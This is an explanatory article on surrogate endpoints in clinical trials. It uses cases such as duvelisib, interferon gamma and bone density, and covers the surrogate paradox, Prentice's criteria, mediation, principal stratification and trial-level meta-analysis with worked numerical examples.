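PI3K inhibitors block an enzyme that helps some cancerous blood cells survive and multiply. In the DUO trial, investigators randomly assigned 319 patients with relapsed chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a slow-growing blood cancer, to either the PI3K inhibitor duvelisib or the older antibody drug ofatumumab. Median progression-free survival was 13.3 months on duvelisib and 9.9 months on ofatumumab, and the FDA approved duvelisib in 2018.

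In June 2022 the FDA warned that the trial's five-year results showed a possible increase in deaths. The hazard ratio for death was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.51. That range runs from a 21% lower death rate to a 51% higher one, so the trial did not prove that duvelisib shortens lives. But the large delay in progression had led doctors to hope for longer survival, and the results showed no sign of it. Many patients on ofatumumab switched to duvelisib when their cancer progressed, which made the two groups more alike and could have hidden a benefit or a harm. Duvelisib's side effects include severe infections and inflammation of the bowel and lungs, some of them fatal.

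In April 2022, the FDA's advisers discussed a similar pattern in trials of other PI3K inhibitors. That month, the maker of umbralisib, another drug in the class, withdrew it after seeing updated data from a trial. The trial had shown longer progression-free survival for patients on the drug, but their overall survival had begun to look worse.

Progression-free survival can improve while deaths increase, even though it counts deaths as well as progressions, because most events early in a trial of a slow-growing cancer are progressions. Suppose that in the first year 50 of 100 patients on the old drug progress and 4 others die, while 30 of 100 on the new drug progress and 8 others die. The total falls from 54 events to 38, so progression-free survival improves, although twice as many patients have died without progressing.

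### Benefits that do not show in the marker

Surrogates can also lead investigators to reject a drug that works. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get repeated, life-threatening infections because their immune cells swallow bacteria but can't produce the burst of reactive oxygen needed to kill them. Researchers expected interferon gamma, an immune-signalling protein, to restore the burst. Fleming and DeMets write that under the original trial plan, the control group would have stayed on placebo only long enough for investigators to measure reactive oxygen production and the killing of bacteria. Before the trial started, the investigators redesigned it to run long enough to count serious infections.

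Interferon gamma reduced serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on either marker. The drug evidently worked in a way the researchers had not thought of. If they had judged it by the markers, as originally planned, they would have concluded that it was useless.

Checkpoint inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs, may show a milder version of this problem. DeMets and colleagues report that across trials, the correlation between these drugs' effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival was only 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.81). They think progression-free survival misses the lasting control of cancer that some patients achieve. They suggest measuring how long each patient's tumour stays shrunken, counting patients who never respond as zero. A drug that doubled both the response rate and the length of responses would then show a fourfold effect. This measure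 might keep some good drugs from being rejected, but it would be no better at detecting unexpected harm.

Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) note in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* that statisticians generally consider a missed benefit the less serious error. For a child with chronic granulomatous disease, the two errors could be equally deadly.

### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, used the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate on average, a better surrogate improves the outcome on average, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that pass the formal tests statisticians had proposed by then.

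The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele used a looser definition of a surrogate in *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (2013), requiring only that patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, whatever the reason. He proved that the paradox can arise only if at least one of three conditions holds.

There are three ways a drug can improve a marker and still harm the patient. The drug may have a direct effect on the outcome that doesn't go through the marker, as fluoride did when it made bones brittle. There may be confounding, even in a randomised trial, because another factor, such as a patient's general health, influences both the marker and the outcome. Or the drug may improve the marker in one group of patients, while a better marker helps only a different group.

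*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (2022) argues that direct effects, confounding, and changes doctors make to treatment after seeing the surrogate are enough to explain why cancer surrogates so often predict well for individual patients but badly for treatments. For example, doctors may give extra drugs to patients whose tumours haven't responded, which narrows the gap in survival. Researchers often propose biological explanations for a particular failure, such as a drug working on the main tumour but not on tumours that have spread from it. These explanations may be true, but the trial data usually can't confirm them.

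### A worked example

A small invented trial shows how a drug can improve a marker that predicts survival and still reduce survival. Investigators randomly assign 100 patients to a drug and 100 to no treatment, and each group contains the same mix of people. In each group, 40 patients would have a bad marker but survive if they did not take the drug. The drug turns their marker from bad to good, and this kills them. The drug does nothing to the other 60. Half of them have a good marker, and only those 30 survive.

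| | Alive without the drug | Alive with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Good marker | 30 of 30 | 30 of 70 |
| Bad marker | 40 of 70 | 0 of 30 |
| All patients | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

Patients with a good marker survive more often in both groups. Without the drug, all of them survive, compared with 57% of those with a bad marker. With the drug, 43% of patients with a good marker survive, and none of those with a bad one do. The drug also raises the share of patients with a good marker from 30% to 70%. A trial that measured only the marker would look like a success, but overall survival falls from 70% to 30%.

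Knowing that the marker causes survival would not have helped. Suppose that a good marker keeps the survivors among the 60 alive, and that correcting a bad one would save the rest of the 60. Then giving all 100 patients a good marker instead of a bad one would save 60 and kill 40, a net gain of 20 percentage points. The drug gives a good marker to an extra 40% of patients, but it lowers survival by 40 points because they are the people whom the change kills. Multiplying the 20-point gain by 40% would wrongly predict that survival rises by 8 points. If the drug works only through the marker, its effect on survival is the average, over all patients, of the change in each patient's marker times the effect of that change on that patient. This can have the opposite sign from the average change in the marker times the average effect of such a change.

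The surrogate paradox can occur even when a good marker harms no one. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example that Chen and colleagues based on antiarrhythmic drugs, using invented numbers. The drug in the example affects survival only by changing the heartbeat. Seventy per cent of the patients are robust, and 98% or 99% of them survive whether or not their heartbeat is regular. The other 30% are fragile, and almost all of them survive with a regular heartbeat but none without it. The drug raises the share of robust patients with a regular heartbeat from 2% to 99%, which barely changes their survival, but lowers the share among fragile patients from 98% to 79%. Across all patients, the share with a regular heartbeat rises from 31% to 93%, while survival falls from 97.4% to 92.5%.

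### What rules the paradox out

Three conditions are together enough to exclude the paradox. Hsiao and colleagues trace them to a 2002 paper by Wang and Taylor, and Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, still need assumptions of this kind when they screen thousands of genes for surrogates of the response to a flu vaccine. For a marker where higher is better, the conditions are:

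1. Among treated patients, those with a higher marker do at least as well on average as those with a lower one.
2. Whatever cut-off one picks, at least as large a share of treated as of untreated patients have a marker above it.
3. At any given value of the marker, treated patients do at least as well on average as untreated patients.

The proof takes one line. Write S₁ and S₀ for the marker with and without the drug, and μ₁(s) and μ₀(s) for the average outcome of treated and untreated patients whose marker equals s. Then, with E standing for the average over patients:

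E[μ₁(S₁)] ≥ E[μ₁(S₀)] ≥ E[μ₀(S₀)]

The left-hand side is the average outcome with the drug, and the right-hand side is the average outcome without it. The first two conditions give the first inequality, and the last condition gives the second. The invented trial of 200 patients meets the first two conditions but not the last, because only 43% of treated patients with a good marker survive, while all untreated patients with a good marker do.

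The most important condition is also the hardest to check for a new drug. A short trial can show how the drug shifts the marker, but comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same marker value requires outcome data for the drug, and an investigator who had those data would not need a surrogate. Hsiao and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore test the conditions only in an earlier study, usually of another drug or other patients. The result carries over only if the relation between marker and outcome is exactly the same in the new study. They think this is unlikely, so they propose measuring how far the relation could change before harm became plausible. A failed test doesn't show that a drug is harmful, because a drug can break one of the conditions and still help patients.

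Yin and colleagues found a test that can rule out the paradox and needs outcomes only from patients on the old treatment. In its basic form, it applies to markers and outcomes that are either good or bad, and assumes that the new drug works entirely through the marker. The investigator must also know, from earlier research, how much a good marker improves the outcome on average. The paradox is impossible if this effect exceeds a certain threshold. One sufficient threshold is the share of patients on the new drug who have a bad marker, plus the share on the old treatment who have both a good marker and a good outcome. The effect is below this threshold in both examples. In the invented trial, which compares the drug with no treatment, the threshold is 30% plus 30%, or 60 percentage points, and a good marker improves survival by 20. In the antiarrhythmic example, the threshold is about 37 points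 and the effect is 30.

If the marker's effect falls short of the threshold, the data can't show whether the paradox is present. The test is also hard to apply, because investigators can't randomly assign people to have a good marker. They have to change the marker with a drug or some other treatment, which may have effects of its own. The test assumes that the drug works only through the marker, which was false for both fluoride and torcetrapib. Yin and colleagues extend their method to drugs with direct effects, but someone must then judge how large those effects could be.

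Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* that no trial can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so investigators can't see whose marker the drug changed. A second drug, given to the same 100 patients, could correct the marker in the 30 who would have died, which would save them, and in 10 others whom it wouldn't harm. The share of patients with a good marker would rise from 30% to 70%, as it did with the lethal drug, but all 100 would survive. A trial that measures only the marker would give the same result for both drugs.

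## Testing a surrogate within one trial

In a trial that measured both the marker and the clinical outcome, investigators can check whether the marker would have led them to the right conclusion. Ross Prentice published the first formal criterion for this check in 1989. Later tests corrected some of its weaknesses, usually by adding assumptions that the trial's data can't confirm.

### Prentice's criterion

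Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate as a measure for which a test of no treatment effect on it is also a valid test of no treatment effect on the outcome. The definition concerns only whether there is an effect. Prentice thought a definition that also required the surrogate to predict the size of the effect would be much harder to apply.

Taken literally, checking the definition would take many trials, to see whether the two tests always agreed. Prentice therefore derived conditions that investigators can examine in one trial. Write Z for the treatment a patient received, S for the surrogate, T for the outcome, and P(T | Z) for the probability of each outcome given the treatment. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set out four conditions:

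1. P(T | Z) ≠ P(T): the treatment affects the outcome.
2. P(S | Z) ≠ P(S): the treatment affects the surrogate.
3. P(T | S) ≠ P(T): the surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S): among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome doesn't depend on the treatment.

Prentice wanted the surrogate to "capture" the treatment's effect on the outcome, so condition 4 can be called the capture condition. It means that once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received doesn't help to predict the outcome. If the surrogate is either good or bad and the capture condition holds, then

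effect on the outcome = effect on the surrogate × gap in outcome between patients with a good and a bad surrogate

where each term is a difference in probability. Condition 3 ensures that the gap isn't zero, so the treatment affects the outcome exactly when it affects the surrogate, as the definition requires.

A surrogate with more than two values can predict the outcome and meet the capture condition without giving this guarantee. In an artificial example by Buyse and Molenberghs, patients with a low, middle or high marker have a 20%, 50% or 80% risk of the outcome, whichever treatment they receive. In a group of 500 patients, the drug moves some from the middle to both extremes, raising the number with a low marker from 50 to 150 and the number with a high marker from 150 to 250. The changes in risk cancel out, so 280 patients have the outcome with or without the drug. A trial that measured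 only the marker would show a large effect, although the drug has no overall effect on the outcome.

The capture condition is very strict, as Prentice showed with breast cancer screening. Investigators might hope to count advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be wide enough that cancers outside it hardly ever kill, but narrow enough that women with an advanced cancer face the same risk of death whether or not they were screened. Widening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet, so there may be no definition that meets both.

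### Why passing the test proves little

Buyse and Molenberghs applied the conditions to a trial of interferon alfa in 190 people with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The drug turned out to be harmful. They used the loss of at least three lines on an eye chart after one year as the outcome, and the loss of at least two lines after six months as the candidate surrogate.

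| | Placebo | Interferon |
|---|---|---|
| Lost two lines at six months | 38 of 103 (37%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |
| Lost three lines at one year | 39 of 103 (38%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |
| Lost three lines at one year, among those who had lost two at six months | 30 of 38 (79%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |
| Lost three lines at one year, among those who had not | 9 of 65 (14%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |

Interferon significantly affected both measures, and vision at six months strongly predicted vision at one year. Buyse and Molenberghs used odds ratios to check the capture condition. The odds of an event are the number of patients who have it divided by the number who don't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. The odds ratio for losing three lines on interferon was 1.93, but after adjustment for vision at six months it was 1.44 and no longer significant (P = 0.34).

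The trial was too small to show whether the surrogate had passed. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio is about 0.7 to 3.0, which includes both 1, meaning no effect remained, and 1.93, meaning the adjustment removed nothing. A significant remaining effect is good evidence against a surrogate, but a nonsignificant one is weak evidence for it, and small trials are more likely than large ones to produce a nonsignificant effect.

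A second problem, which a larger trial would not solve, is that the capture condition compares patients by a marker measured after treatment began. Randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start, but treated and untreated patients who later have the same marker value may differ in other ways. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) warn that this comparison has no valid causal interpretation unless the marker value is as good as random among patients with the same treatment and the same measured characteristics.

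A hypothetical trial shows how badly this can mislead. Half the patients are robust and half are frail. Without treatment, the robust patients have a good marker and 90% survive, while the frail patients have a bad marker and 50% survive. The marker does not affect survival. A drug gives every frail patient a good marker and, through a separate mechanism, raises survival to 100% among the robust and 80% among the frail.

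| | Alive with a good marker | Alive with a bad marker | Alive in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70 of 100 |
| The drug | 90 of 100 | no such patients | 90 of 100 |
| A second drug that only corrects the marker | 70 of 100 | no such patients | 70 of 100 |

Among patients with a good marker, 90% survive with the drug and 90% without it, so all four of Prentice's conditions hold exactly. But none of the drug's benefit comes through the marker. The survival rates are equal because the treated patients with a good marker include frail patients, who lower the group's survival by as much as the drug raises it. If investigators then used this "validated" surrogate to test the second drug, they would see the same improvement in the marker and expect 20 more survivors per 100 patients, but no more patients would survive.

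### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, addressed the problem of non-significant results. They replaced the pass-or-fail test with an estimate of how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect adjusted for the surrogate ÷ unadjusted effect)

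If the adjustment removes the whole effect, the proportion is 1. Freedman and colleagues suggested accepting a surrogate only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval exceeds a chosen value, such as 0.5 or 0.75. Under this rule, a small trial can no longer pass merely because it is small, since its interval will be wide.

They tried the method on a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. The effect on heart attacks and coronary deaths, measured as the logarithm of the odds ratio, was −0.261, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.122. After they adjusted for each man's cholesterol one year into the trial, the effect was −0.131, with a standard error of 0.134. The proportion explained is therefore 1 − (0.131 ÷ 0.261), or 0.50. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 5.91.

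The interval is so wide because the formula divides by the unadjusted effect, which is barely two standard errors from zero and could be as small as −0.02. Dividing by a number that may be close to zero can give almost any answer. Freedman and colleagues could conclude only that cholesterol explained at least some of the benefit. They calculated that the unadjusted effect needs to be about four standard errors from zero for the method to work well. If a surrogate explained the whole effect, a trial like this one would then have a 92% chance of showing that it explained at least half, compared with 39% at two standard errors. With the same drug, reaching four would take roughly three and a half times as many men. Even at eight standard errors, the chance of showing that the surrogate explained at least three quarters would be only 73%.

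Buyse and Molenberghs objected that a trial that has measured the effect on the outcome so precisely doesn't need a surrogate. That is true, but researchers validate a surrogate to use it in later trials. Their stronger objection is that the quantity isn't really a proportion, because it can fall below 0% or above 100%. Suppose a drug prevents 10 deaths per 100 patients by improving the marker and causes 5 by some other route. The unadjusted effect is 5 fewer deaths and the effect adjusted for the marker is 5 more, so the marker "explains" 200% of the benefit. If the drug instead caused 2 deaths through the marker and prevented 5 by another route, the marker would explain −67%. A value outside the range can therefore mean that the drug has opposing effects, or it can be due to chance. In the eye trial, the estimate was 45% and the interval ran from −30% to 435%.

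The answer also depends on how investigators measure the effect. *Evaluating Surrogate Marker Information using Censored Data* (2016) describes a later approach by Wang and Taylor, who estimated the effect that would remain if the surrogate had the same distribution in the treated group as in the control group. For the eye trial, this means weighting the results of interferon patients as if only 37% of them, the share on placebo, had lost two lines at six months. The weighting reduces the difference between the groups at one year from 16 points to 6, so the proportion explained is 62% rather than 45%. Both figures are valid, but the 62% is calculated from differences in percentages and the 45% from logarithms of odds.

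Imprecise measurement can make a good surrogate look worse. Freedman and colleagues pointed out that a man's cholesterol varies from day to day and that a single reading after a year can't represent more than seven years of treatment. Even if cholestyramine worked entirely by lowering cholesterol, adjusting for that reading would leave some of the benefit unexplained. Confounding can make a poor surrogate look better. In the invented trial of robust and frail patients, the proportion explained is 100%, although none of the benefit comes through the marker.

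### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis tries to separate the part of a drug's effect on survival that passes through the marker (the indirect effect) from the part that doesn't (the direct effect). *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes the ideal surrogate as one that the whole effect passes through. At the other extreme, a drug may change the marker and survival by entirely separate routes.

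To define the two parts, write S₁ and S₀ for a patient's marker with and without the drug, and T(1, S₀) for the patient's outcome on the drug if the marker somehow stayed where it would have been without the drug. Then, with E again standing for the average over patients:

indirect effect = E[T(1, S₁)] − E[T(1, S₀)]

direct effect = E[T(1, S₀)] − E[T(0, S₀)]

The two add up to the drug's total effect. But researchers cannot observe T(1, S₀) for any patient whose marker the drug changes, because a patient who takes the drug has the marker value that the drug produces.

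Investigators can estimate the average of T(1, S₀) by reweighting, as in the eye trial calculation. The 6 points that remained there would be interferon's direct effect, and the other 10 its indirect effect through vision at six months. But this interpretation requires investigators to have measured at the start, and adjusted for, anything else that influences both the marker and the outcome. People whose disease was already advancing quickly when the trial began probably lost more vision both at six months and at one year, so reweighting without adjusting for this would be misleading. The method also fails if a side effect of the drug influences both the marker and the outcome.

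### Principal stratification

In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed grouping patients by the pair of marker values each would have with and without the drug, to avoid comparing unlike patients. For example, one group has patients whose marker would be bad either way, and another has patients whose marker would be bad without the drug and good with it. Treatment can't change a patient's pair, just as it can't change their age or sex at the start of the trial, so treated and untreated patients within each group, called a principal stratum, are still comparable.

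Gilbert and Hudgens (2008), in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, turned this idea into something investigators could estimate. For an outcome such as infection, coded 1 if it happens, they considered the treatment's effect among patients whose marker would be a with treatment and b without it:

CEP(a, b) = P(T₁ = 1 | S₁ = a, S₀ = b) − P(T₀ = 1 | S₁ = a, S₀ = b)

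CEP stands for "causal effect predictiveness", and T₁ and T₀ are the outcomes with and without treatment. A good surrogate must meet two requirements. Among patients whose marker would be the same with or without treatment (a = b), treatment should have no average effect on the outcome, which Gilbert and Hudgens call average causal necessity. Among patients whose marker would change by more than some amount, treatment should affect the outcome on average, which they call average causal sufficiency. Ideally, larger changes in the marker also go with larger effects on the outcome.

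In the invented trial, the robust patients have a good marker with or without the drug, but the drug still raises their survival from 90% to 100%. The marker therefore fails average causal necessity, even though it meets all of Prentice's conditions.

In a real trial, however, investigators can't see which stratum a patient belongs to, because they observe each patient's marker only with treatment or only without it. In the eye trial, 37% of patients on placebo and 54% on interferon had lost two lines at six months. Interferon may have caused the loss in 17% of patients and changed nothing for the rest. The same percentages would arise if it had prevented the loss in all 37% who would have had it on placebo and caused it in a different 54%. So, ignoring chance, interferon may have changed the six-month result of anywhere from 17% to 91% of patients, and a larger trial would not narrow this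 range. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, note that even infinitely many randomised trials would not reveal how a treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome are related in individuals.

Investigators therefore have to add assumptions. They might assume that interferon never protects anyone's sight, which would make the share 17%. Gilbert and Hudgens studied HIV vaccine trials, where the problem is smaller because people who receive a placebo have almost no immune response to HIV. Investigators still don't know how strongly each of these people would have responded to the vaccine, but they can predict it from a measurement made on everyone at the start, such as the response to an unrelated vaccine. They estimate how this measurement relates to the HIV response in the vaccinated group, then apply that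 relation to the placebo group.

This method assumes that the starting measurement can predict infection only through what it reveals about the HIV response. The assumption fails if people who respond well to the unrelated vaccine are more resistant to infection in general. The method also assumes that the HIV vaccine doesn't affect who becomes infected before investigators measure the immune response. This is reasonable if they measure the response early, when few people have been infected.

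Principal stratification also doesn't show whether the marker causes the benefit. In the invented trial, the drug gave the frail patients a good marker and raised their survival by 30 points, but the change in the marker didn't cause the gain. Yin and colleagues cite counterexamples by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, in which one surrogate reliably predicts the treatment's effect but fails the principal stratification criterion, and another meets the criterion but is useless for prediction.

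### Using a surrogate without trusting it

Some recent work tries to use a doubtful surrogate without first deciding whether it is valid. In *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026) consider trials where the outcome is missing for some patients, and they estimate the treatment's effect in two ways. The cautious estimate uses the surrogate to help fill in missing outcomes but allows treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value to fare differently. The other estimate pools the two groups, assuming that Prentice's capture condition holds among patients with the same starting characteristics. Pooling makes the estimate more precise, but it is biased if the assumption is false.

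Their method, SACES, mixes the cautious estimate with the pooled one. For each possible mixture, it takes the squared distance from the cautious estimate, subtracts the part that chance alone would produce, and adds the mixture's variance. It chooses the mixture with the lowest total. If the two estimates are far apart, the surrogate is probably misleading, and the method gives the pooled estimate little weight.

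Liu and colleagues tested it on a public dataset of 2,139 adults with HIV from the ACTG 175 trial. They compared zidovudine alone with three other regimens, using the CD4 count at week 20 as a surrogate for the count at week 96, which was missing for 37% of participants. The table gives the estimated advantage of the other regimens at week 96, in cells per cubic millimetre.

| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
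|---|---|---|
| Capture condition not assumed | 62 | 44 to 80 |
| Capture condition assumed | 31 | 24 to 39 |
| SACES mixture | 60 | 44 to 82 |

The estimated effect was half as large and looked far more certain when the capture condition was assumed. There was good reason to doubt that assumption, because patients on the other regimens did better at week 96 than patients on zidovudine with similar counts at week 20 and similar starting characteristics (P = 0.006). SACES gave the pooled estimate a weight of only 8%.

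SACES protects best against a surrogate that is badly wrong. When the capture condition was only moderately false, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time in simulated trials of 1,000 patients. The problem disappeared with 20,000 patients, more than most trials enrol. SACES also needs the outcome for a good share of patients, because without it there is no cautious estimate to compare with. It can therefore make better use of an incomplete trial, but researchers still have to wait for outcomes. The outcome in the HIV example was itself a CD4 count, so the analysis does not show how well early counts predict illness or death.

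### From one drug to the next

A single trial can measure the individual-level association quite precisely. Buyse and Molenberghs also analysed the eye trial using the number of letters each patient could read. After accounting for treatment, the correlation between the six-month and one-year counts was 0.75, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 0.82. But to predict what another drug will do, investigators need to know how an effect on the surrogate translates into an effect on the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs proposed the "relative effect", the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. They estimated it at 0.94, with an interval from 0.20 to 3.15, using the logarithms of the odds ratios for losing lines of vision. They calculated that ten times as many patients would have narrowed the interval to 0.73 to 1.20.

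Even a precise ratio would come from only one treatment. Applying it to another drug assumes that the ratio is the same for every drug and every size of effect on the surrogate. Margueritte and colleagues note that under mild assumptions, investigators can rescale any marker that a treatment changes so that the average effect on the marker equals the average effect on the outcome. A match between average effects in one trial is therefore no evidence that the marker is a good surrogate. They propose combining several markers into a score so that the treatment's effect on the score matches its effect on the outcome in each type of patient, which is harder to achieve by accident. But their method still requires the capture condition and assumes that the relation between markers and outcome holds in the new trial.

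Prentice tied his definition to the treatments under comparison for this reason. He thought blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs. He allowed that evidence from one treatment could extend to closely related ones, for example from one mammography schedule to another, but was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general. He cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, where men in the intervention group had better blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits than the control group, but without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. One possible explanation he considered was that lowering a risk factor may never fully undo the effect of earlier years. In that case, a man whose cholesterol has just fallen to a given level is at higher risk than a man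 who has always had that level, and cholesterol fails the capture condition.

In *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, Hsiao and Parast (2026) argue that whether a surrogate meets such conditions in a completed study is arguably irrelevant, because the investigators already know the treatment's effect on the outcome. This goes a little too far, since a surrogate that clearly fails with one drug deserves less trust with a similar one. But success with one drug does not show that the surrogate will work for another, particularly one that acts differently on the body. Investigators have to compare several trials to find out how much the relation between surrogate and outcome varies between treatments.

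## Testing a surrogate across many trials

To learn how well a drug's effect on a surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome, statisticians collect randomised trials that measured both. They treat each trial as a single observation and check whether trials with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. FDA's programme for qualifying surrogates requires this kind of evidence, according to the Institute for Progress. *Meta-analysis for the evaluation of potential surrogate markers* (Daniels and Hughes, 1997) and *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) present two early versions of the method. *A New Frequentist Implementation of the Daniels and Hughes Bivariate Meta-Analysis Model* (Jackson, Sweeting and colleagues, 2025) offers a new way to fit the 1997 model.

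### The two-level model

The model of Buyse and colleagues has one level for patients and another for trials. Let Z be 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for the comparison group. For a patient in trial i, the surrogate S and the outcome T are

S = sᵢ + aᵢZ + e

T = tᵢ + bᵢZ + f

Here sᵢ and tᵢ are the averages in the comparison group, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the drug's effects on the surrogate and the outcome. The last terms, e and f, are the distances between this patient and the average of the patient's own group. The trial level links the two effects:

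bᵢ = c + d × aᵢ + uᵢ

The slope d is the extra effect on the outcome that goes with each extra unit of effect on the surrogate, and uᵢ is the part of the effect on the outcome that the surrogate doesn't predict. In cancer trials the effects are usually logarithms of hazard ratios.

Each level has its own R², which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect prediction). The individual-level R² is the squared correlation between e and f. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in bᵢ that aᵢ explains.

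The individual-level R² can be high while the trial-level R² is low. If healthier patients have smaller tumours and also live longer, tumour size predicts survival within every trial, even if drugs that shrink tumours more don't extend survival any more than other drugs do.

Conversely, a surrogate can predict drugs' effects across trials even when it predicts individual outcomes poorly. A doctor can't use a bone scan to predict very well which woman will break a hip, because falls also matter and most women in a trial never have a fracture. Averages over thousands of women may still show that drugs which raise bone density more also prevent more fractures. Kawaguchi warns against applying such a result to individuals, since it doesn't show that a patient whose density rises on treatment will avoid a fracture.

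Each trial gives only estimates of aᵢ and bᵢ, which contain chance error, so a small trial can fall far from the line even if the surrogate is perfect. The two-level model is meant to separate this error from real differences between trials. In slides published by EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, Tomasz Burzykowski notes that this is difficult when the chance error is larger than the real differences, and that the calculation may not produce an answer. The method is not specific to medicine, and AI developers could apply it to past comparisons between systems. But it needs treatments that differ in how well they work, because there would be no slope to estimate if every drug had the same effect on the surrogate.

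Randomising patients within each trial does not prevent confounding across trials, because trials are not randomly assigned to have large or small effects on the surrogate. Trials of stronger drugs may have had sicker patients or longer follow-up, for example, and such differences can create or hide an association between effects on the surrogate and effects on the clinical outcome.

### The surrogate threshold effect

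Burzykowski and Buyse introduced the surrogate threshold effect in 2006 to help investigators draw conclusions about a particular new drug, which they can't do from a trial-level R² alone. The threshold is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which investigators can predict a benefit on the outcome with a stated confidence, usually 95%.

Suppose that past cancer trials give a slope of 0.6 and an intercept c of zero, and that the prediction error (the standard deviation of uᵢ) is 0.10, all on the log hazard scale. A new drug has a hazard ratio of 0.80 for progression-free survival, whose logarithm is −0.223. The predicted effect on overall survival is 0.6 × −0.223 = −0.134, a hazard ratio of 0.87. The 95% prediction interval, −0.134 ± 1.96 × 0.10, corresponds to hazard ratios from 0.72 to 1.06. The drug probably prolongs survival, but it has about a 9% chance of shortening it.

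To predict a benefit at 95%, the upper end of the interval has to be below zero on the log scale. The threshold is the point where it equals zero:

0.6 × log(HR) + 1.96 × 0.10 = 0

log(HR) = −0.327, so HR ≈ 0.72

A drug therefore needs a hazard ratio below about 0.72 for progression-free survival before investigators can predict that it prolongs overall survival.

This calculation leaves out several sources of uncertainty, most of which make the true requirement stricter. It assumes that the slope is known, although investigators may have estimated it from a dozen trials. If the real slope were 0.4, the threshold would be 0.61. It also assumes that the new drug's effect on the surrogate is known. A trial with about 400 progressions or deaths estimates a log hazard ratio with a standard error of roughly 0.10, and allowing for that moves the threshold to 0.68. The threshold would be stricter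 still if the intercept were above zero, which would mean that drugs with no effect on progression tend to shorten life. The calculation also assumes that the new drug resembles the old ones.

The threshold can be high even for a trusted surrogate. *Validation of the Surrogate Threshold Effect for Change in Bone Mineral Density* (Eastell, Vittinghoff and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that a drug must lower systolic blood pressure by at least 7.4 mm Hg before one can confidently predict fewer strokes. A drug that lowered it by 5 mm Hg would fall short, although it would very probably prevent some strokes. A result below the threshold therefore leaves open whether the drug works.

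### Cut-offs for the strength of association

Assessment bodies often want a simpler rule. Many researchers treat a trial-level R² above 0.65 as strong, though no regulator has made that figure binding. IQWiG, Germany's institute for assessing drugs, uses the correlation R instead of R². It counts a correlation as high only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85, and as low if the upper end is at most 0.7. For surrogates that meet neither condition, it considers the surrogate threshold effect.

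One objection to fixed cut-offs is that some accepted surrogates miss them. The Institute for Progress gives diastolic blood pressure (the lower number in a reading) an R² of only 0.58 for stroke.

More seriously, R² depends on which drugs were in the trials. With the same slope of 0.6 and prediction error of 0.10, R² is 0.76 if the drugs' effects on the surrogate have a standard deviation of 0.30, but only 0.26 if the standard deviation is 0.10. The first figure is above the usual cut-off and the second is far below it, yet the surrogate predicts the outcome equally well in both cases, and the surrogate threshold effect is 0.72 in both. The surrogate threshold effect is therefore usually the better guide to a decision, because it is the effect on the surrogate that a new trial has to show.

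### Bone density and fractures

Bone mineral density is the first surrogate to pass through FDA's qualification programme. In 2013 Mary Bouxsein, a Harvard researcher, and an international group of academics founded the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint (SABRE). Nearly every osteoporosis trial had already measured bone density, so the team didn't need to run new ones. But the records belonged to about 15 companies, and some had changed hands through mergers and licensing deals, so the team had to find each dataset and negotiate the legal terms for using it. ASBMR's *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025) reports that the final collection covered 52 randomised trials and 160,000 patients.

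In *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024) analysed the 22 placebo-controlled trials that had recorded both hip bone density and fractures. The trials had 122,235 participants in total. The researchers converted readings from different makes of scanner to a common scale and used the same definitions for most fractures. For each trial, they calculated how much more hip density had changed on the drug than on placebo, in percentage points, and how much the drug had reduced the risk of fracture. They then fitted a line through the trials, giving more weight to those with more precise results.

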